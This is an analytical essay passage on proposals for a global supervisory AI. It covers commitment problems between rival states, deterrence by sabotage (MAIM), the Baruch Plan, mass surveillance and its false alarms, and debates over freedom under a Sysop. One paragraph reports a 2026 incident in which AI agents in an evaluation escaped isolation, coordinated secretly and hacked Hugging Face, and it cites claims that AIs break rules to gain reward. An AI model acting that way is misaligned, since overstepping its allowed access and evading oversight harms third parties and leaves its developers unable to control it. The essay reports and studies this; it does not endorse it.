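The builder would also prefer to avoid the war. With the same odds and costs, it expects 0.3 from fighting and 0.6 from peace if it keeps its promises. Both states would therefore gain from an enforceable agreement. But once the supervisor is running, the builder can raise its own share from 0.6 to 0.9 by breaking its promises, and the rival knows this.

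The result depends heavily on the cost of war. At a cost of 0.1, the rival accepts the supervisor only if it is certain that the builder will keep its promises. At 0.4, it expects only 0.1 from fighting, so it accepts the supervisor however little it trusts the builder. A nuclear war could easily cost more than that. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) therefore find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to prevent a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a war over AI would be especially likely if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. An AI race could also increase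 the chance of a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The builder might try to compensate the rival before the supervisor takes power. In the example, suppose that a fraction s of all the value at stake falls within this earlier period. Even if the builder handed over everything then and later broke its promise, the rival would get only s + 0.1(1 − s), which reaches 0.3 when s is about 22%. If the supervisor might rule for centuries, the few years before it takes power probably make up far less than 22% of the total, in which case no early transfer would be large enough. The builder might also use the supervisor to take the transfer back.

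Uncertainty about whether the project will succeed makes the rival less likely to attack, because the rival keeps its present share of 0.5 if the supervisor fails harmlessly. The table shows the minimum trust the rival needs to hold back, given this uncertainty.

| Chance that the supervisor works | Minimum chance that the builder keeps its promises |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 22% |
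| 50% or less | None needed |

This fits the view in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) that reassurance becomes more feasible when rivals are unsure whether the United States could use AI to dominate them, or would want to. But the example also implies that the rival needs more trust as the project comes closer to success, so a government that watched calmly for years might become dangerous near the end.

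Patell and Guest examine several ways for the United States to make a promise of restraint believable. A public pledge puts its reputation at stake, but American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to. Spending money on gestures of goodwill does not help much, because an aggressive government would also spend it to be left alone until it was strong enough. The United States would have a material reason to keep its promise if it put valuable assets in escrow and would forfeit them for breaking its word. In the example above, however, the builder gains 0.3 by cheating, so it would have to deposit nearly a third of everything both states value, beyond the reach of its own supervisor.

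Governments also change, so a promise that today's leaders make sincerely may not bind their successors. Patell and Guest therefore also consider building the restraint into the AI, much as Delaney suggested. Rivals would then have to verify that the known systems had the restraint, that there were no secret systems without it, and that the AI would pass it on to every AI it helped to design. Nobody can yet do this reliably. Patell and Guest also note that a rival might need reassurance only until it caught up. But if a supervisory AI stopped everyone else from building an equally powerful system, rivals could never catch up and would need reassurance indefinitely.

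Even a fully believable promise not to subjugate other countries would address only part of their fear. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that a great power might lash out either because it expects a rival to subjugate it or because it expects superintelligence itself to threaten humanity. A government that fully trusted American intentions could still want to stop an American supervisor because it doubted that American engineers could make the system safe.

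States could avoid much of the commitment problem by bargaining over the shift in power before it happened. They might agree, for instance, that none of them will build the system alone. A rival would not have to rely on the goodwill of an all-powerful state, but it would need some way to stop another state from building the system alone anyway.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states prevent one another from seizing dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power holds back because its victim could destroy it in return, whereas under MAIM a state would hold back because its rivals would disable its project before it was finished, starting with covert attacks and escalating to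 missile strikes on data centres if necessary.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states should above all deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. It also recommends verification measures, discussions of which activities would provoke sabotage, and data centres placed away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers a mathematical reason why nuclear deterrence might not carry over to AI. The 2025 paper starts from a nuclear first strike that has probability π of wiping out the enemy's arsenal. If the strike costs I to launch and a failed one brings retaliation worth D, it pays only when the prize is worth more than

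(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 12 when the strike is 90% likely to work, or 910 when it is only 10% likely to. Secure retaliation therefore makes peace more stable. The paper's model of an AI race has no equivalent to secure retaliation. The winner dominates the loser completely, and both are ruined if the winner's AI escapes control, so a state gains no safety by holding back.

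That conclusion depends on the loser's nuclear weapons becoming useless. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, the loser of an AI race would still have its missiles, and nuclear deterrence would partly survive.

Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns detection. Jason Ross Arnold, who wrote the AI Frontiers essay on mistaken judgements about a rival's data centres, raises several further problems. A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. The work may be spread over a dozen or more laboratories. Governments may plant false information about their progress. Spying to monitor a rival also looks much like spying to steal its technology, so it may raise tensions.

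Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Fearon describes the same trap with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can safely trust the other. Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1, the side that strikes first has a 75% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.2 by fighting. Each can expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 0.55 to stay peaceful, and the prize is too small to give both that much. If striking first gives a 65% chance, each needs only 0.45 and peace is possible. A technology that rewards the first attacker can thus cause a war that neither side wants.

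Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They add that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The first reply seems right, and it matters for a supervisory AI because the builders would face the threat of sabotage even if every government rejected MAIM. The second is weaker, because a fast takeoff would leave little time to deter anyone, and it is one of the cases in which governments would most want a supervisor.

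Critics also doubt that states could agree on what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that nuclear deterrence succeeds because everyone recognises a nuclear launch, can see it coming and knows who is responsible. The last step towards superintelligence may have none of these features. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate vague limits. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though the generals did not specify how destructive an attack would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody knows who carried it out.

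This last point is true of the project but not of what happens afterwards, because a government that loses a data centre to an unknown attacker may retaliate against the wrong country. A vague limit also works best when crossing it would be an unusual act, such as bringing down a power grid. AI companies automate a little more of their own research every month, so a government could cross the limit without making any single decision to do so.

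The danger of escalation is harder to answer, even if states start with small attacks as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends. Rehman and colleagues object that the threat might not deter a determined state, because the worst sabotage can do is destroy the programme, which the state would also lose by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even then, because the state has to spend money on protection and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that deterrence could slow the most advanced projects for a while but find a permanent halt implausible, so a builder who needs to succeed only once might outlast its opponents.

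Governments may not accept the vulnerability that MAIM requires. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, identifies the lack of a clear American policy for deterring theft and sabotage as a significant gap. It recommends committing the United States to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals an AI model or attacks AI infrastructure. These responses are meant to deter sabotage, whereas MAIM relies on rivals being able to carry it out. If other powers adopted similar policies, each would protect its own project while keeping the option of attacking the others', and the early, easy forms of sabotage that were supposed to prevent a war would become riskier.

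### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical test of whether great powers will hand a dangerous technology to a common authority came in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. On 14 June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would be punished swiftly, and Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the system was working.

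Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a ban on nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls as they went along. The Soviet Union objected to giving up its veto in the Security Council, where it was usually in a minority. It regarded foreign inspectors as a threat to its secrets and foreign ownership of its atomic industry as interference in its internal affairs. It also objected to opening its territory while the Americans kept their bombs. In July, the United States exploded two of them in tests at Bikini Atoll, which probably made agreement harder.

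The Commission approved the American proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could block the proposals in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The quarrel over the order of the steps was a commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have had to disclose its facilities and give up its programme first, and then rely on the United States to disarm. The Americans worried that if they destroyed their bombs first, they would have to rely on the Soviet Union to accept inspections. Even if both sides had sincerely wanted control, that would not have been enough to settle the dispute, and historians disagree about how sincere either side was.

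In some ways, governments would have more reason to resist a supervisory AI than Baruch's authority. The authority would have controlled only one technology, leaving governments their conventional forces, and it would have been run by people, whom governments could lobby, replace or ultimately defy. A government that disliked a supervisory AI's decisions might have no recourse.

But refusal was a better option for Stalin than it might be for a government today. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, his spies had supplied much of the design, and he could reasonably expect to catch up within several years. In the meantime, the small American arsenal could not have conquered his country. A state that is years behind in AI might have no such prospect, and would have to choose between accepting the system and attacking it. Unlike an atomic bomb, a superintelligence might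 also escape its builders' control and turn on them, which gives rivals a stronger common interest than they had in 1946.

Even though a machine has no nationality, the Soviet complaint about being outvoted would probably return as a dispute over who had chosen the AI's goals and written its training data. Turchin and colleagues compare a proposed international AI laboratory to Baruch's plan. Such a project might ease this dispute by letting rivals help design the AI, but it would have to begin before one country was far enough ahead to see no need for partners.

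States have accepted some control over nuclear technology. Nearly all have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires most members to admit inspectors. But the treaty let five powers keep their weapons, and it allows members to leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A supervisory AI would have to demand more of the great powers than the treaty does, and it might not let states withdraw.

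### Whether a disaster would bring consent

Bostrom and Turchin and colleagues both suggest that a catastrophe could bring governments to accept a central authority that they would otherwise refuse.

There is a reasonable argument for this. In the earlier example, the rival fought because victory would give it everything. Suppose a disaster convinces it that a world of uncontrolled AI is worth 30% less, even to the winner. Its expected gain from war falls from 0.3 to 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.15, and it will now accept the supervisor if it sees at least a one-in-six chance that the builder will keep its promises, down from two in three. A disaster could therefore make the rival much more willing to accept the supervisor, even if the builder is no more trustworthy.

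Governments have a third option that the calculation leaves out, besides war and someone else's supervisor. After a real disaster, they could tighten control over the AI companies on their own territory, which would appeal to them because it gives them more power. The disaster might also make them more suspicious of one another. If an American AI caused it, Chinese leaders might conclude that the world needs a supervisor but that Americans should not build it.

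Even the Second World War, which killed tens of millions of people, did not persuade the most powerful governments to give up much control. The victors founded the United Nations but gave five great powers a veto over any action by the Security Council. The countries that would have had to give up the most power for the UN to control them therefore gave up almost none. Baruch presented his plan for international control of atomic energy only ten months after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when the danger was no longer theoretical. The bombings made governments take international control seriously enough to negotiate for months, but they also made the bomb look indispensable to the Soviet Union, which did not have one.

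An incident in July 2026 provides a more recent test, though it was much milder than the catastrophe Turchin and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The incident was a public example of AI agents escaping the limits their developers had set. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on it as evidence that AIs already knowingly break rules to gain reward.

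Authorities responded under their own laws. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times.

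The American federal government had already shown that it could halt a leading AI system within its own jurisdiction without a world authority, which makes the case for surrendering power to one less pressing in Washington. On 12 June, a month before the break-in, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode and argues that, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the result amounts to one in practice.

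The European Commission is a partial exception, since it exercises powers that 27 countries have pooled. Under the EU's AI Act, it can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. But the member states agreed to the Act in 2024, before any of these incidents, and created the institutions behind it over several decades. They can still vote on future EU laws or leave the Union, as the United Kingdom did. The inquiries apply this existing authority to two American companies without transferring new power from any government to a common body.

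In 2026, governments moved mainly towards controlling AI nationally. A few months of reaction to a limited incident cannot show what they would do after thousands of deaths, and national rules might later become the basis of an international system. But officials who can inspect, delay or withdraw the most powerful models in their country have gained a strategic asset, which a supervisory AI would require them to give up.

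## Surveillance, false alarms and refusal to cooperate

Even if governments agreed to install a supervisory AI, it would have to watch the people they govern, many of whom might refuse to cooperate. How closely it would have to watch them depends on how much control it has over the physical world. Yudkowsky's Sysop could let people attempt almost anything, because a forbidden command would fail. A less powerful AI could not undo the release of a virus, so it would have to detect the preparations and stop them. To do that, it would need to know what people are doing in places where they now expect to be alone.

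### What it would have to see

The supervisor might be able to prevent dangerous AI with fairly impersonal surveillance. Turchin and colleagues list scarce resources that a global authority could restrict, including supercomputers, programmers and chip factories. In 2019 they put the number of chip factories at around 200, and they thought a home computer without a network connection was probably too weak to run an advanced AI. As long as that remains true, a supervisor could guard the factories and data centres and leave most people alone. But it would also need to recognise dangerous AI, and Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Goertzel and Joel Pitt's point that no clear line separates AI built for particular tasks from AI with general abilities. Without a clear line, the supervisor would have to examine a great deal of innocent programming.

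Biological weapons would require much closer monitoring than nuclear weapons. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, points out that producing nuclear weapons involves large objects, some of them visible from space. A few people in a small laboratory might make a biological weapon, and inspectors would have to check their work at the level of molecules. The paper compares the monitoring needed to that of a pervasive surveillance state. Today's surveillance falls far short of this, since it has not stopped even the illegal drug trade, despite the very large flows of money involved. Watching the laboratory work might not be enough either, because the same equipment can serve vaccine research and weapons research. The AI might have to judge a scientist's purpose from her messages, purchases and friends.

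### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom gives the best-known argument for watching everyone in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the alternative history, a government might close its physics departments, but someone would leak the secret or rediscover it abroad. It might confiscate all the glass, but some people would hide theirs. Explosions would destroy many cities, and the survivors would probably live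 with informants and police raids.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

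Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, each with an imaginary example.

| Example | What goes wrong | Whether watching individuals would help |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Yes, and it may be the only general protection |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by using devastating weapons first | Doubtful; stronger control at home could even make wars worse |
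| Worse global warming | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster | Usually unnecessary, because authorities can penalise polluters afterwards |
| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment that seemed safe destroys the planet | Hardly, because nobody is plotting anything |

The case for mass surveillance depends mostly on weapons that individuals can use. Punishment will not deter someone who is willing to die, and Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. Changing people's motives would not help much either, because some weapons would need only one willing user. Halving the number of people willing to use them might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. The remaining option is to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an attack.

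As an example, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer network. An AI classifies the wearer's activity and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can replace it. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output, and savings on crime might exceed that.

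Neither people nor countries could opt out. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, then a state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters terrorists. He also argues that it may be too late to start building the system once the danger appears, because it would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead.

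He himself warns that universal monitoring could help despots to survive rebellions, allow an intolerant majority to impose its views, and make people guarded and conventional. Even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a bad government could switch on. He suggests reducing this danger by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate. His argument covers only acts that almost everyone condemns, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

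Some dangers have less intrusive remedies than surveillance. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also stop a biological weapon. Where these defences work, they are much easier to accept because nobody has to monitor other people. But they must be ready before the attack, and they would not stop a nuclear explosion.

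### Whether the cure could be worse

The economist Bryan Caplan had argued eleven years earlier that the remedy might be the greater danger. In a book chapter that he quotes on the website Econlib (2008), he describes a "particularly scary scenario" in which exaggerated fears of doomsday lead people to create a world government that becomes totalitarian. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

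The worst totalitarian regimes of the last century did not last long. Caplan's Econlib preview of the chapter (2005) notes that Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin's death and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao's. Caplan thought a future regime might last longer if technology solved the succession problem and no free countries remained as rivals. A supervisory AI could meet both conditions, because it would not grow old and its job would include preventing rivals.

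Caplan acknowledges that his 5% is a guess, and it covers every route to a totalitarian world, so it does not measure the risk from a supervisory AI. He also wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. His historical evidence is that governments' attacks on a problem have often done more harm than the problem itself. This is a good reason to ask whether a danger is real, but a much weaker reason to do nothing about a real danger.

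Caplan and Bostrom are also comparing different kinds of disaster. Civilisation could recover from the death of 15% of humanity, but perhaps not from a tyranny that nobody can remove. Suppose someone considers permanent tyranny five times as bad as devastation. If a surveillance system raises the chance of tyranny by 2 percentage points, it has to lower the chance of devastation by more than 10 points to be worth building for that person. Nobody can measure either change precisely, so a person could accept most of Bostrom's analysis and still reasonably refuse to wear the tag.

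### One real plotter in 800

Even an honest and very accurate system would accuse mostly innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass destruction, and that each year the AI detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It catches 990 plotters but also flags about 800,000 innocent people, because innocent people outnumber plotters by eight million to one. Only about one in 800 of the people it flags is a real plotter.

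These figures are only illustrative, but they can be compared with Bostrom's. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The example has about 808 innocent suspects for every plotter caught. He also mentions, as an extreme measure, locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. A suspect in the example has about a 0.12% chance. If one person in a million is plotting, or 8,000 people, the ratio falls to about 101 innocent suspects for each plotter caught. False alarms are therefore hardest to justify when plotters are rare, and at such times the public may never have seen an attack.

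A more accurate AI would help a great deal if it made fewer false accusations. But catching 100% of plotters instead of 99% would still leave 800 innocent suspects for every plotter.

| Innocent people flagged each year | Number flagged | Innocent suspects per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 808 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 81 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 8 |
| 0.00001% | 800 | 0.8 |

A second check could have a similar effect. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 80 innocent people and 980 plotters remain flagged. But the mistakes may not be independent. If the AI flags a woman because she studies viruses and writes angry messages, a second check of the same facts will probably flag her again.

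The ten plotters who escape notice each year create pressure in the opposite direction. If a single plotter could kill billions, the AI would have to catch all 1,000 every year. With a 99% chance of catching each one, independently, it would catch them all in about one year out of 23,000. Even a 90% chance of catching them all in a given year requires a detection rate of about 99.99%. The easiest way to miss fewer plotters is to act on weaker suspicion, which means acting against more innocent people.

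How much people would mind false alarms depends on what happens to the suspects. Police in England and Wales carry out roughly half a million stop and searches a year, so 800,000 short conversations worldwide would be a modest burden. Imprisoning 800,000 innocent people every year would be an atrocity. Between these extremes, someone might lose a job or a licence to work in a laboratory because of a false alarm.

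Some grievances would remain even with very few errors. The AI would repeatedly suspect innocent people who resemble plotters, such as chemists or members of a religion or political movement that had produced attackers, whereas if its mistakes were random, a person would have less than a 1% chance of ever being wrongly suspected in 80 years. Suspects might also be unable to challenge the evidence, because explaining how the AI recognised a plot could help the next plotter. Since the AI would intervene before anyone was hurt, even its successes would look like arrests of people who had done nothing. An AI that made no mistakes would still have to observe 8 billion people to find 1,000 plotters, and some philosophers hold that supervision takes away freedom even when nobody notices it.

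### Political resistance and sabotage

Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that large-scale surveillance is ethically problematic and faces major political resistance. They thought the public was unlikely to support a far-reaching network for the sake of AI risk alone. But they saw a strong trend towards surveillance for other reasons, and thought a system for policing AI might later use that surveillance. Bostrom likewise imagines society drifting towards full monitoring because each step is convenient. People may accept parts of a system that they would reject as a whole. For example, those who would vote against a freedom tag may already carry a phone that records where they go.

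The way advocates present the idea can also turn people against them. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, has warned that draconian proposals make advocates of AI safety look like the problem. The reception of Bostrom's paper is a mild example. He chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" as a reminder of how governments could misuse such a device, and he gave no overall verdict on the idea. After he presented it in a TED talk, an Oxford student newspaper ran the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. Readers who saw only the headline could reasonably have thought he was campaigning for mass surveillance.

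People can refuse to cooperate without openly objecting. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that regulation may fail if AI developers see the rules as an annoyance and follow only the letter of them. The technicians and officials that a supervisory AI relied on could do the same.

Resistance can also be destructive, and Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Walker warns of sabotage. In *Human Extinction and Farsighted Universal Surveillance*, Walker (2012) considers a world full of microscopic sensors and argues that many private details are irrelevant to security. He suggests that the public would probably be more willing to accept the system if it masked those details. If his warning about sabotage is right, surveillance has to respect privacy to be effective, and protecting privacy would make people safer.

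Even a small minority of refusers could cause serious trouble. Suppose that 1% of the world's people, or 80 million, refuse to wear a tag or keep damaging it. If the AI treats them all as suspects, it has 100 times as many innocent suspects as in the earlier example. Even if all 1,000 plotters are among them, only one refuser in 80,000 is a plotter. If the AI leaves them alone, it loses sight of any plotter who joins them. Harsh treatment might also turn a few refusers into plotters.

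Masking might not reassure them. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that it can work, because researchers have identified individuals in many supposedly anonymous datasets. This objection is strong if the masked recordings reach human officials or hackers, who could compare them with other records, but weaker if an AI examines and deletes the recordings without showing them to anyone. Peterson and colleagues favour a design of that kind, a decentralised network of automatic monitors that reveal information to humans only when it meets criteria agreed beforehand, though they admit it would be difficult to build.

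According to Peterson and colleagues, William Binney, then a senior official at the American National Security Agency, started a monitoring programme called ThinThread that encrypted data about individuals. The agency could decrypt the data only if a judge found probable cause to connect the target with a serious crime. The agency cancelled the programme shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar one that lacked these protections. The episode suggests that privacy safeguards may be technically possible, but also that citizens have reason to doubt whether their government will keep them.

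### Cameras in London and France

Nobody has tried to monitor the whole world, but governments have used automatic cameras to enforce traffic rules, and some drivers have attacked the cameras. London's Ultra Low Emission Zone charges owners of older, more polluting vehicles £12.50 for each day they drive in it, and cameras identify the vehicles by their number plates. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, extended the zone to the whole city on 29 August 2023. The Metropolitan Police recorded 510 crimes involving stolen or damaged cameras between April and August of that year, and nearly 1,000 by November. Five local councils also challenged the expansion in the High Court and lost.

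The scheme survived, and Transport for London, which runs it, kept repairing the cameras. A year after the expansion, Transport for London reported that more than 96% of the vehicles seen in the city met the emission standards. Khan won re-election in May 2024.

French drivers did much more damage. In July 2018, the government lowered the speed limit on many rural roads from 90 to 80 kilometres per hour, and that November the "yellow vest" protests began over fuel taxes and the cost of living. By January 2019, vandals had put almost 60% of the country's speed cameras out of action, according to the interior minister, Christophe Castaner. The government rebuilt the network, partly with taller cameras that were harder to reach, but a law passed in December 2019 allowed local authorities to restore the 90-kilometre limit on some roads.

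Automated enforcement outlasted the sabotage in both countries, which suggests that angry citizens can't easily destroy such a system. But a traffic scheme can work with many broken cameras, because a driver who escapes a charge today will probably pay one next week, and most people replace their cars or slow down anyway. A system meant to stop every plot has much less room for failure. If 60% of its sensors stopped working for two months, plotters might have enough time to succeed.

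Neither case is a clean test of Walker's claim about privacy, because many of the London protesters objected mainly to the cost and the French protests were largely about money. A supervisory AI that charged people nothing might provoke less anger, or it might provoke more by watching bedrooms instead of roads. Its robots could repair sensors faster than a city council can, and it could identify many of the people who damaged them. It would be most vulnerable while workers were still installing the sensors, unless it relied on phones and cameras that people already owned.

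## Whether people would be free under a benevolent supervisor

Even if a supervisory AI caught every plotter, never accused an innocent person and aimed only to do people good, some opponents would still object that nobody living under it was free. Whether they would be right depends partly on what the AI did, but mostly on what freedom is.

### The challenge of March 2001

Much of the argument that led Yudkowsky to abandon the Sysop Scenario took place on Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists, many of them libertarians. On 15 March 2001, Yudkowsky explained there that people under a Sysop would own their "computronium", matter organised for computing, but that its interface would return an error message if they tried to use it to violate anyone's rights. Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, objected that his own tiny robots would have made his computronium, so nobody else should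 decide what he did with it. He preferred living free at the risk of destruction to living safely in a cage, though he thought either would be better than the present, which he compared to a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

Yudkowsky's standing challenge to such critics was to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would not let them do. Wanting the robots "fully under my control" did not count, because a critic had to say what he would do with them. Yudkowsky himself thought that "No decrement of freedom is involved."

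Robert Bradbury proposed making a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky thought this was probably child abuse, though it might be acceptable if a real woman, without coercion or false beliefs, had become willing to be copied, modified and erased. Justin Corwin wanted to test a point in game theory on simulated minds of roughly human intelligence, hurting most of them, and then erase them all. Yudkowsky asked how Corwin would like to discover that he was himself a simulation without rights, and said Corwin would have to run the experiment in less detail, so that it created no persons.

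Both proposals make a weak case for liberty, since they involve creating people in order to destroy them. But they show how much a Sysop would have to decide, including which simulations are persons and what counts as consent. A member who signed as Emlyn said that nobody could answer the challenge without knowing what the Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how far one expected the Sysop to decide correctly. That reply exposes a weakness in the challenge, which asks for an example of something that people *should* be able to do. If the Sysop always judges correctly, it forbids only what people should not do, and no example can succeed. A critic therefore has to deny either that the Sysop would always judge correctly or that correct judgement is enough.

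Jim Fehlinger doubted that the Sysop's judgement would stay correct. He pointed out that it would have to out-think any group of people who might conspire against it, so it would have to keep improving itself as they did, perhaps for ever. Over so long a time it might change in a way nobody had foreseen. He asked whether a person could leave the Sysop for good, alone or with a friend, and whether everyone could agree to leave together. Yudkowsky answered that people could leave in a "lifeboat" if the scenario broke down, but he did not say whether they could leave while it was working. A few minutes earlier, he had told Corwin that a departing starship would consist of matter under the Sysop's control, and that its crew would use tools that produced more such matter at the next star. His Sysop would therefore not allow people to leave for good, though some later designs include a right of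 exit or a fixed term.

Fehlinger's worry is more serious if the yearly risk stays constant than if it falls over time. If a Sysop has a constant 0.01% chance each year of becoming oppressive, the chance that it does so is only 0.8% within 80 years, but about 10% within 1,000 years and 63% within 10,000. The longer periods matter because Yudkowsky hoped that people would live without limit. If the AI instead gets better at guarding against its own faults, so that the yearly risk halves every century, the total risk never reaches 2%.

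The argument resumed that August when Anders Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, wrote that enlightened despots fail because they need accurate information about what everyone wants. A Sysop would have to process roughly as much information as the whole of society, and it would have to grow whenever anything in society became more complex. Either it would limit everyone's growth or civilisation would spend most of its resources on monitoring itself. Atkins replied that the Sysop need only be as intelligent as the most complex single being, and might send copies of itself wherever people went. He expected the resources it needed to stay fairly steady, like those spent on electricity or government today. That much intelligence may be enough to supervise people acting alone, but not Fehlinger's conspirators. If a million minds as clever as the Sysop worked together, it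 would have to out-think all of them at once. If it couldn't, it might have to stop people from becoming more intelligent, even though many Extropians very much wanted to.

Sandberg also thought there were probably threats that no finite computation could recognise as dangerous. A Sysop would have to either confine people to activities it could check or accept some risk. Atkins answered that the Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself and see what happened. But a simulation shows only what a program does while the simulation is running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The Sysop could avoid some of this difficulty by letting a program run and blocking only the harmful act, if it could always react in time.

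In December, on another mailing list, Bone objected that "safe" is a subjective value judgement. Atkins had described the aim as the most perfect universe that physics allows, and Bone doubted that anyone could define this in a way everybody would accept. He also thought that safety always requires giving up some liberty, and gave the reaction to the 11 September attacks as an example.

### Non-interference and non-domination

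Most of these exchanges treat freedom as what philosophers call negative liberty, in which a person is free to the extent that nobody prevents him from doing what he might choose to do. Yudkowsky's Sysop does well by this standard. Its interface stays invisible until its user aims a laser at a neighbour's house. Commenting on this interface in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that omnipotence "does not imply meddlesomeness, or intrusiveness". The user loses the option of burning down the house, but his neighbours keep all the options they would have lost in the fire.

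The philosopher Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of a tradition called republicanism, thinks freedom requires more than non-interference. In his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. Until a reform of 1965, for example, French law allowed a husband to object to his wife's taking a job. A woman whose husband never objected suffered no interference, but she worked by his permission and had a reason to keep him in a good mood, so she lacked what Pettit calls freedom as non-domination.

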